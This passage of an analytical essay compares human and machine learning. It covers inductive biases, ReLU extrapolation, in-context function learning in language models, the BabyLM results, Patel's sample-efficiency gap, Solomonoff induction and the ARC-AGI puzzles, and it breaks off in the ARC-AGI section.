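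Both sides seem right, but they answer different questions. The bound can certify a particular network, because anyone can train it and measure its compressed size. It does not explain why a network with a small compressed size can fit photographs. Wilson answers that real data tend to have low complexity too. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this possibility, along with the idea that people collect and classify data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. They also consider the more modest view that data have low complexity in some domains and not others, which has the advantage that researchers can test it one domain at a time. Madhow and Wang's theorem, which appeared two months later, needs a similar assumption, that a small network can explain the data.

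### Why ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines

So far the question has been which fit a network chooses. Far outside the training data, the type of unit also matters. In a network with one input x and one hidden layer of ReLUs, the output is

f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

Each unit with nonzero wᵢ is zero on one side of the point x = −bᵢ/wᵢ and linear on the other, so it has one kink. A unit with wᵢ = 0 only adds a constant. To the right of the last kink, units with positive wᵢ are on and units with negative wᵢ are off, so the output is a straight line with slope Σ aᵢwᵢ, summed over the units that are on. To the left of the first kink, the output is also a straight line, but the units with negative wᵢ are on instead.

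Adding layers doesn't change this. A unit in the second layer receives a sum of functions made of straight pieces. Its input can cross zero at most once within each piece, so the unit adds a finite number of kinks. However many layers there are, the output has a last kink and is a straight line beyond it.

A repeating pattern shows the consequence. The three-unit network

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2)

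rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again as x goes from 0 to 3. This matches a zigzag exactly. After that it keeps rising, and at x = 10 it gives 8, where the zigzag would be back at 0. Some of Herzog and Goldwater's participants continued a single V as a zigzag, which no ReLU network of this kind can do indefinitely.

More training data cannot fix the problem. Suppose the target is a sine wave between −1 and 1, and the network fits a thousand cycles of it perfectly. If the network's final slope is not zero, its error eventually grows without limit. If the slope is zero and the output stays at a height h, the mean squared error over whole cycles is ½ + h². This is at least ½, the variance of the wave, so the network does no better than always guessing the average.

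A network built from S-shaped units levels off at a constant far from the data, because each of its units does. It therefore extrapolates much like ALM, whereas a ReLU network extrapolates more like EXAM. The resemblance to EXAM is only partial, because EXAM takes its slope from the examples near the edge of the training range, while some of a ReLU network's kinks may lie well outside that range.

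The proof also covers a ReLU network with many inputs, as long as the inputs vary along a straight line. It doesn't cover transformers, which combine their units with other operations, so language models must be tested separately.

### Function learning inside a prompt

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave language models a task much like the one psychologists give people. The models saw up to 49 pairs of numbers in a prompt and had to predict the output for one more input, using in-context learning alone. The main experiments used the Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

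The researchers drew the functions from Gaussian processes with known kernels, so they knew the right prior for each one. They used the smooth kernel and a rough one, the Matérn ½ kernel, whose functions are jagged at every scale. With a length-scale of 1, two inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.995 under the smooth kernel and 0.905 under the rough one. They used length-scales of 1 and 8 with each kernel and drew 200 functions for each of the four combinations. They repeated this for functions of one, two, three and four inputs. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 29, and the outputs included some noise.

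Akata and colleagues compared the models with Gaussian process regression on the same data, which they used as a practical lower limit on error. Their upper limit was nearest-neighbour prediction, which simply copies the output of the closest example.

The Qwen models' errors were well below those of nearest-neighbour prediction, and generally approached those of Gaussian process regression as the number of examples grew. The 14-billion-parameter model was clearly better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion one was not significantly better than the 14-billion one. Functions of four inputs were no harder than functions of one. On functions with short length-scales, the models beat Gaussian process regression after a few examples. No learner can beat exact Bayesian prediction with the true prior on average, so either this result was due to chance or the Gaussian process regression was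 an imperfect reference.

Other families of models did less well. Among the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter one beat nearest-neighbour prediction, and only occasionally. The Mistral models did very badly, and the larger was worse than the smaller. Because the test inputs came from the same range as the examples, even the good results provide little evidence about extrapolation.

### Do language models expect rough functions?

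To estimate the models' biases, Akata and colleagues used a method from research on people. For each prompt, they worked out what a Gaussian process with a given kernel would predict, then calculated how probable the language model's answer was under that prediction. For functions of one input, the answers were most probable under the rough kernel and least probable under the smooth one, even when the functions themselves were smooth. The pattern reversed with more inputs, and for functions of three or four inputs the answers were most probable under the smooth kernel.

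Akata and colleagues warn that their method favours rough kernels. A rough kernel usually leaves more uncertainty about the next output, so it gives more probability to answers far from its best guess. Suppose a smooth kernel predicts 0 ± 0.1, a rough one predicts 0 ± 0.5, and the language model answers 0.3. That answer is about 15 times as probable under the rough kernel, although the best guess under both kernels is 0.

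When the researchers applied the method to answers from a Gaussian process with the smooth kernel, it again favoured the rough one. Its results for language models, whose kernel is unknown, are therefore weak evidence. The researchers then tried correcting the method by adding the same extra variance to every kernel's predictions, and smoother kernels fitted the language models better in some cases. Among smooth kernels, those with short length-scales still fitted best.

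Another reason for caution is that the analysis assumed an output variance of 1, while the paper gives the functions a variance of 0.001. The evidence that these models expect jagged functions is therefore weak, though there is better evidence that they expect outputs to change over shorter distances. Either expectation would set them apart from people, who tend to expect smooth and predictable functions. In an earlier study by Coda-Forno and colleagues, GPT-3 matched people more closely, favouring rising functions as they do. Akata and colleagues did not test periodic kernels, so their results do not show whether a language model would continue a wave.

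They also tried to change the bias by training models further on smooth functions of one input with a length-scale of 8. They used two methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct outputs, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers according to how close they are to the correct outputs. Both methods changed only a small set of added weights. The table gives the average log-probability of the models' answers under the smooth kernel after 2,000 steps. Values closer to zero mean a better match.

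| Model and test functions | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion, rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion, rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Reinforcement learning moved both models towards the smooth kernel on both kinds of function. Supervised fine-tuning did so only for the smaller model on smooth functions. Akata and colleagues suggest that models memorise their training data under supervised fine-tuning but learn something more general under reinforcement learning. Memorisation would not explain why supervised fine-tuning did slightly worse for the larger model even on smooth functions, at least at this length-scale.

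Every score in the table uses the same kernel, so broad posteriors cannot explain the differences. But a model that just becomes less erratic will score better under any kernel. This seems to have happened with a Llama model, whose answers became more probable under all the kernels after training. Longer training by either method also brought the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's errors on new functions closer to those of Gaussian process regression, which is a practical gain in sample efficiency whether or not the model's prior changed.

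### Where one bias does not suit every task

For language, the biases of current networks seem to work well. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that the hard limits on what a language model can represent matter less than the soft constraints within those limits. The two they name are that language models learn more easily when words that help to predict each other are close together, and when changing one part of the input has little effect on the output. In a study they co-wrote with Kallini and others, models learned English more easily than any of the artificially distorted versions tested. The models could still learn the distorted versions to some extent, which is consistent with a soft constraint.

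Transformers are less suited to exact procedures. For example, a standard transformer that has learned to copy sequences of 2 to 10 symbols fails completely on sequences of 16 to 20. Changing how the network represents positions helps, and also tuning its internal functions helps more, but neither step solves the problem. Part of the tuning used sequences of up to 15 symbols, so the improved design had some information about sequences longer than 10. When Teney and colleagues tuned a design to one exact procedure, the gains rarely carried over to others.

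On simple children's stories, by contrast, tuning improved next-word accuracy at 11 of 12 network sizes, by 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. Gains were relatively larger for computer code than for English. Teney and colleagues suggest that code may share some of the systematic structure of the algorithmic tasks. All their networks were tiny by current standards, and they accept that such differences may vanish with more data. They did not tune one design to several tasks at once, so a single transformer might still suit both language and arithmetic.

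A bias towards simplicity helps on some kinds of data and not others. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), an earlier experiment found that strengthening this bias improved results on images. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) for evidence that the bias suits images but not tables. One plausible reason is that tables often contain sharp thresholds, such as the age at which a pension starts, and a network that favours smooth functions will blur them.

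A simplicity bias can also make a network rely on the wrong part of the input. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which either of two features was enough to separate the classes. The first needed a single straight cut, while the second needed several but left a wider gap between the classes. The networks still relied on the first.

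## How much less data people need, and why

Current language models take in far more words before becoming fluent than any person does, though how many more depends on what one counts. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put a child's total by the age of five at about 50 million words. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives 105 million by the age of four, a deliberate overestimate that assumes someone talks to the child at 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day.

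The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a much-discussed version of the comparison in June 2026. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million by adulthood. The most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a model divides text. Dividing one by the other gives these ratios:

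| Person | Words so far | Model with 10 trillion tokens | Model with 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 50 million | 200,000 times as many | 2 million times |
| Child of 12 | 100 million | 100,000 times | 1 million times |
| Adult | 200 million | 50,000 times | 500,000 times |

Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold". The gap is that large for an adult only if the model was trained on 200 trillion tokens, which is high in Patel's range.

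These ratios compare how much data the learners receive, but the learners end up knowing different things. A large model also learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, which no five-year-old knows. A fairer test of sample efficiency is to train a model on as many words as a child hears and then measure what it has learned.

### Training a model on a child's budget

Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2, a language model from 2019, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

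The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, measures this more carefully. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. Bazin and colleagues collected the best results:

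| Learner | Training words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 0.75 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 0.86 |
| Individual adults | | about 0.9 |
| Adults' pooled judgements | | 0.96 |

GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns to predict the next word from the words before it and, at the same time, to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. The winners of both text-only tracks in 2025 built on it and hid hard-to-predict words more often than easy ones. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes like these to the design or the training task worked best. The most popular idea was to present simple text before complex text, as a child might meet it, but this has not helped consistently when people choose the order.

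So a model trained on a child's word count can come fairly close to adults on this test. Repetition helps the model, since the rules have allowed ten passes over the text since 2025. In the larger track that amounts to a billion words of exposure, while a child hears each sentence once. Frank's remark is compatible with these scores, because a model taking BLiMP has to choose between sentences and a toddler has to produce them.

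The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who had only heard simple questions might instead move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" Both rules fit "Can the boy sing?", just as several rules fit 9, 15, 21, yet children learn the right one. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, small models hardly beat chance at forming questions, and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million.

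This shows a difference in inductive bias that depends on how the network is trained. Futrell and Mahowald cite a study by Ahuja and colleagues in which networks trained with a more realistic objective learned the right rule from the same examples that had led earlier networks to the wrong one. Those examples did not come from speech to children, so it is still unclear whether the new objective would also work on the input a child gets.

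Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded from the first BabyLM challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized data set, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. This conclusion seems right for common constructions but too generous for rare ones. The 2026 challenge should give a broader picture, as it has a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*), and the official tests now also compare the order in which models and children learn words.

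### What one example of a new word is worth

Children also learn what to expect of words in general. In a 2002 study by Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for objects grouped by shape. They then expected new names to apply to objects of the same shape too. Psychologists call this kind of expectation about categories in general an overhypothesis. It is a prior learned from earlier tasks, and it lets a child learn a new noun from very few examples.

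*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested small transformers for the same ability. The models trained on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which each noun always went with the same shape word (here "mundi") while the words for colour and texture varied. Across 120 training runs, the models always preferred the right shape word for nouns from training. For new nouns they scored 50% to 52%, where chance is 50%.

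That last result is less damaging than it sounds, because even a perfect learner should score about 50% when nothing has indicated which shape the new noun goes with.

A smaller test in the same paper is more informative. It gave the models one example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then asked about zulls. Cacioli's Bayesian model has a parameter α that measures how much the members of a category vary in shape. If ten shapes are equally common overall, the probability that the next zull is also sallo is

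(1 + α/10) / (1 + α)

The Bayesian model estimated α at 0.005 from these sentences, which makes the probability more than 99%. From a scrambled version it estimated 0.78, which makes the probability only 61%. The transformers raised the average rank of "sallo" from 5.65 to 4.28, but they raised it almost as far, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. They had apparently learned that a recent shape word is likely to come up again, not that zulls are sallo.

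This result arose at least partly because the models had never trained on the new nouns. Their internal representations of any two of these nouns were nearly identical, so they could hardly have distinguished zulls from anything else. The sentences also followed a few fixed templates, which made shortcuts easy. The experiment shows that this kind of training can fail to produce an overhypothesis, but a richer set of sentences might well change the result.

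### Children and a network on the same categories

In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) gave 24 children aged five to seven and an image-recognition network the same invented categories to learn, such as "modis". Size, shape or pattern defined each category. The learners saw six pairs of pictures, with labels on one, three or all six pairs. In the "aligned" sets, little besides the defining feature varied between the contrasted objects, so it was easy to see which feature mattered. In the "misaligned" sets, other features varied as well.

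| Defining feature | Children, 1 label | Network, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, aligned | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Shape, misaligned | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Pattern, aligned | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Pattern, misaligned | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Size, aligned | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Size, misaligned | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

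With one label, the children did far better than the network on shape but far worse on size. In the misaligned size categories, the children got about half the answers right even with every pair labelled, while the network made no mistakes after one label. Across all the categories, extra labels made no reliable difference to the children's performance.

The children seem to have learned efficiently here because they had a strong prior, and to have done worse when that prior didn't suit the task, as the counting argument would lead us to expect. The comparison between the children and the network was imperfect, though. The network went through its pictures 200 times, and its training signal indicated whether the two objects in an unlabelled pair belonged together. The children saw each pair for six seconds and heard only "Look at these!"

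### What evolution could supply

If people learn quickly because they have good priors, evolution may have supplied some of those priors. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, describes humans as "intelligent from the start". Noam Chomsky made the same kind of argument earlier for innate grammar. He reasoned that what children hear fits infinitely many grammars, so something other than the data must make them choose the same one.

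Patel objects that the genome is too small to serve as the equivalent of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. By Patel's count, the genome holds 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, whereas a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. But each of the genome's roughly 3 billion letters is one of four and needs only two bits, so the total is about 750 megabytes rather than 3 gigabytes. Patel puts the brain's synapses at 100 trillion, which leaves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each.

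The genome therefore cannot specify an adult's knowledge connection by connection. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime.

But a strong prior can have a short description. The linear kernel, 1 + xx′, takes only a handful of symbols to write down, and a learner who has it can extrapolate a line from two points. It is better to compare the information in the genome with the evidence a child receives. For an ideal Bayesian learner, one bit of innate information can at most double the prior probability of the right solution, which has the same effect as one bit of evidence. McCoy and Griffiths's network had a perplexity of 19.67 on speech to children, or log₂ 19.67 ≈ 4.3 bits per word. At that rate, 50 million words contain about 215 million bits. The genome contains 6 billion bits, and its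 protein-coding part alone contains 60 to 120 million.

Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and nobody knows how much of it affects what children expect. Still, the genome's size does not rule out a powerful innate prior. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that human brains look increasingly like scaled-up primate brains, which is some evidence against a large, uniquely human prior. But an innate bias need not be specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald argue that the success of language models is compatible with innate biases, and undermines only the view that they must be narrow and absolute.

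Experiments with adults show how much priors matter but rarely where they come from. In a 2018 study by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple platform game in less than two minutes, but took more than 20 when the objects were disguised so that players couldn't recognise them. In a smaller version of the game, most such changes barely affected a program that learned by trial and error, since it had never relied on knowing what the objects do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong essay, uses this result to argue that people learn quickly largely because of what they already know. The argument is convincing, but people must have learned in childhood that keys open doors, rather than inheriting that knowledge genetically.

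### Senses, company and choice

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. Patel estimates that counting this sensory input would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the ratio to between 100 and 10,000. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the total at or above the amount of text used to train a leading model, which would leave no gap.

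Most of the sensory input counted in such totals is repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives the example of someone sitting in a room looking at a screen, whose eyes take in an enormous number of bits but very little new information. Blindness provides a more direct test of whether the volume of data matters. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that vision probably accounts for more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else. This is strong evidence that the volume of sensory data matters little, but weaker evidence against the idea that words are easier to learn alongside the things they name, because a blind child can still hold a cup while someone says "cup".

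Other researchers put more weight on how people learn. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, the psychologist Caroline Rowland argues that children learn language quickly because their learning is physical, social and self-directed. BabyLM has tested crude versions of this idea, with little success so far. No entry in 2024 beat the organisers' models at learning from text with pictures. In 2025, models that could get feedback from a larger "teacher" model generally scored below those trained only on text. A language model correcting sentences is a poor stand-in for a parent, so these results are better evidence about current methods than about children.

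The kind of language these models are trained on also seems to make little difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children either have quite different biases from language models or use something that a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking. Children also vary in how much speech directed at them they need. Tsimane children, who grow up in a community of foragers and farmers, hear very little.

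Choosing one's own data can, in principle, greatly reduce how much a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a scale of 1,000 positions where the answer changes from no to yes. By always asking about the middle of the remaining range, the learner needs about 10 questions, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With positions chosen at random, it usually takes hundreds of questions to find the exact point.

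It is much less clear that children choose this well. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* observes that they will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a game more or less at random. A child might notice something new on each viewing, so the repetition may be less wasteful than it looks. BabyLM entrants have found that ordering the training text according to what the model is learning substantially affects results. Choice is therefore a plausible part of why people need less data, but children don't choose most of the speech they hear.

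### Larger networks and better algorithms

The brain has about 20 times as many synapses as Patel's estimate of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model, and larger networks learn more from each example. Patel uses a standard formula to argue that size cannot explain the gap. It gives a model's error in predicting text, L, from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

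E is the error that scaling cannot remove. When a model makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power, the parameter term is β/α times the data term. Making the network infinitely large removes the parameter term, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without changing the error. This cuts the number of tokens needed by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). DeepMind researchers estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28 in 2022, which gives a factor of about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10.

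The algebra is right, and 8.5 is far below 50,000, but the formula only describes training in which a model reads each text about once. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, reading the same text up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much text. If the two gains multiplied, they would come to a factor of 34, still far below 50,000. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that training extremely large networks on little data, in large steps, would put them on a different curve from the one the formula describes. This proposal is speculative and would need to be tested.

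Better algorithms have already produced large gains in games. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of how a game works and uses it to try out moves before making them. After about two hours of actual play on each of a set of Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, though it still did badly on some games that require long exploration. Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice, and that a person has to stop paying attention to the world to rehearse a game in their head. Whether EfficientZero is sample-efficient therefore depends on whether the examples it generates count as data.

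### Is pretraining the right thing to count?

The main reply to Patel is that the comparison mixes up pretraining, which corresponds to acquiring a prior, with in-context learning, which corresponds to using it. A pretrained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, much as an adult would. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the same point about driving, since a teenager's 30 hours of lessons come after nearly two decades of learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's number but objects that it measures "the wrong loop".

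Patel had anticipated the point about driving, and estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if the teenager's 16 years of experience count as training. Byrnes adds that nobody can yet take a general learning algorithm, give it 18 years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours.

The reply seems right that pretraining and a driving course are different things to measure. If so, the gap is smaller but does not disappear, because children also acquire their priors from less data. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM's budgets do not develop reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the circuits for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 50 to 100 times what a child hears by the age of five, and 17-month-olds can already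 learn a new noun quickly. The ratio is much smaller than a million, but it probably understates the difference, since a model whose circuits have just appeared is far less capable than a leading one.

Text may also be an inefficient way to acquire this ability. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a transformer on 160 million tokens of artificial grid patterns, each produced by a hidden rule that the network had to infer. It then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network starting from scratch. The patterns also prepared it better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. Some of the remaining gap may therefore be due to what networks train on rather than how they learn.

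Models also need more examples than people do to learn a new skill after pretraining, and the data needed to acquire a general prior cannot account for this. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have. In reinforcement learning, a model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

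Patel's evidence comes mostly from job advertisements and the companies' spending, which show how much data the companies use but not how little they need. A company that trains a model once and sells billions of sessions with it has little reason to use fewer examples. In a controlled comparison, researchers would teach the same unfamiliar skill to people and to a pretrained model, and count the examples each needed to become equally reliable.

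People also keep what they learn, whereas a model that learns a new notation from examples in its input loses it once those examples are gone. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concedes that lasting learning from a few real experiences will probably need methods that leading language models do not yet use, and predicts that those methods will use far more computation on each experience.

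## Build the prior in, learn it, or rely on scale

If people need fewer examples than machines because they start with better priors, designers of learning machines could work out what people assume in advance and build it in. They could instead build in very little and rely on general methods that improve with more data and computing power. A third option is to look for a single prior that suits almost any problem, and the main candidate is a preference for short computer programs. Meta-learning systems such as TabPFN are a compromise, because people design the training tasks and a general-purpose network learns from them.

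### Characters as drawing programs

The best-known success of built-in structure is Bayesian program learning, which Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2015. They tested it on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people.

The method treats a character as a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the simple pen movements that make up each stroke, and how the strokes connect, such as whether one starts at the end of another or partway along it. Running the program again with small variations produces the same character as another person might draw it. The researchers built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes, and the method learned from drawings in 30 of the alphabets which movements and connections are common.

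Given one image of a new character, Bayesian program learning searches for programs that could plausibly have drawn it, then calculates how likely those programs would be to produce other images. In the main test, the learner had to find the matching character among 20 from the same unfamiliar alphabet. Bayesian program learning chose wrongly 3.3% of the time, people 4.5%, and a standard deep network 13.5%.

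Neural networks later caught up on recognition. In 2017, a network with no built-in representation of strokes reduced the error to 1.5% by comparing patches of two images in turn. But in a 2019 progress report, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum pointed out that researchers had adopted easier versions of the test and had made less progress on Omniglot's other tasks, such as drawing new examples of a character. Building in strokes clearly made learning from few drawings more efficient, but it doesn't help with photographs of dogs, for which someone would have to design another prior.

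### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued against this kind of design in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Over 70 years of AI research, he wrote, researchers repeatedly built in their own understanding of a problem, made quick progress, and then lost to simpler methods that used more computing power. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same pattern occurred in Go, speech recognition and image recognition. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it, chiefly search and learning, keep improving, while built-in knowledge helps for a time and then gets in the way. Sutton concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", a line that Ebtekar and colleagues quote.

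Image recognition shows how this happens. Researchers once designed by hand the features a program should look for in a picture. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, beat those programs while assuming much less. Ebtekar and colleagues add that since Sutton's essay, designs with even less built in have largely replaced convolutional networks.

Which design works better depends on the amount of training data. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2021) compared transformers with convolutional networks. The transformers did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million images, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million. The assumption built into convolution was useful, but it no longer helped once there was enough data to learn the same thing from.

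Sutton's lesson is about which research is most productive as computing gets cheaper, whereas sample efficiency is about how well different learners do with the same data. So people may learn quickly because they have strong priors, even if writing such priors by hand is a poor use of research effort. The lesson also doesn't remove the need for a bias, since a transformer has one too, though its designers chose it less deliberately.

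### A preference for short programs

If you type random bits into a computer that can run any program, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a short program comes up far more often than a long one. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, uses these probabilities as a prior. The learner keeps every program whose output begins with the data so far and weights each program's prediction by its prior probability. If a 50-bit program prints 9, 15, 21 and goes on adding 6, and the shortest program that continues with 149.5 instead has 90 bits, the 50-bit program gets 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as much weight.

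The case for this prior rests on a guarantee that needs no assumption about where the data come from. Suppose a learner who gave probability p to what actually happened pays a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits. Let ξ be a weighted mixture of predictors, in which predictor νᵢ has weight wᵢ. The mixture gives any data x a probability of at least wᵢνᵢ(x), because the other terms in the sum cannot be negative. Taking logarithms gives

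penalty of ξ − penalty of νᵢ ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret, the amount by which it does worse than νᵢ. If νᵢ is a program of n bits with weight 2⁻ⁿ, the total regret is at most n bits, however much data arrives.

The same inequality shows how much a wrong built-in prior can hurt a learner's predictions. For example, suppose two learners predict a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit repeats the previous one nine times in ten. One has a built-in assumption that the digits are independent coin flips. The other gives that assumption a weight of 0.999 and the true rule a weight of 0.001. The table gives their average regret against someone who knows the true rule.

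| Predictions made | True rule ruled out | True rule given a weight of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 bits | at most 5.3 bits |
| 100 | 53 bits | at most 10 bits |
| 1,000 | 531 bits | at most 10 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 531,000 bits | at most 10 bits |

A learner that rules out the true hypothesis incurs about half a bit of extra loss on every prediction, while one that only considers it unlikely incurs at most 10 bits in total. Those 10 bits are negligible over a million predictions, but over the first ten, the second learner may do no better than the first. Designers can therefore use a vague prior when they expect a lot of data, but they need a more informative one when they expect only a handful of examples.

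### Short in which language?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because no program can determine in general whether another program will ever produce more output. Ebtekar and colleagues treat the method as an ideal limit for a learner with unlimited computing power.

A more serious objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. This also applies to explaining neural networks by their preference for simplicity. Translating between two languages takes a program of fixed length, so switching languages changes the regret bound by at most that length. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, the difference hardly matters for a library's worth of text, but for a sequence as short as 9, 15, 21, it could easily change which continuation the learner favours.

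Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length relative to the information a learner already has. To refer to the text of *Hamlet*, someone new to the play needs the full text, someone with an internet connection needs a short command, and someone who knows it by heart needs only the title. Their computer can look things up in a store of background information, q, which might hold a snapshot of the web. A program can then use any language in q with a short instruction, so a learner does not have to commit to one.

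Write M^q for Solomonoff induction with access to q. They prove that on any data x, the regret of M^q against a predictor with code p is at most

log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)]

plus a constant that depends only on the choice of computer. M^(p,q) is the same method with access to p as well as q, so the expression measures how much the code p would help someone who already had q to predict the data. A program with next year's share prices written into it would beat M^q by a wide margin, but nobody can write that program now. A program that contains an endless string of random digits is infinitely long, so a bound based on length would say nothing about it. The new bound is still small, because random digits don't help anyone predict x.

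This is a good answer for a learner with a lot of data, but a weaker one for a learner with few examples, because three yes-or-no answers contain at most three bits and the constant could easily exceed that. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose a computer that keeps the constants small, which makes the choice of computer part of the prior. The theorem also makes simplicity depend on what a learner already knows, much as Goodman's answer to "grue" relied on the history of a language.

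Some evidence suggests that people have a bias of this relative kind. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (Zhou, Nagy and colleagues, 2026), people learned real melodies note by note, recalled them, and continued them. In the paper's model, a learner looks for a short program that reproduces the melody, such as a run of rising notes followed by a repeated one, and stores useful pieces in a library. A later melody that reuses a stored piece takes less memory to describe and less searching to work out. People's recall errors tended to simplify the melodies, and people responded more slowly where the model placed a boundary between pieces. The version of the model with one library for the current melody and another for all melodies predicted people's choices best. In simulations, a model whose grammar never changed did worst overall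 because it had to start from scratch with every melody.

### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it knows. The ARC Prize foundation runs three versions and compares them in its *Leaderboard*. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Many rules will fit the examples. If the shape that turns blue is both the largest and the leftmost in every example, "recolour the largest shape" and "recolour the leftmost shape" both fit. The puzzles are meant to require only basic notions, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so they test how a solver uses a prior that people share.

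ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but is harder for machines. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a study found that people can solve all ARC-AGI-2 tasks without training.

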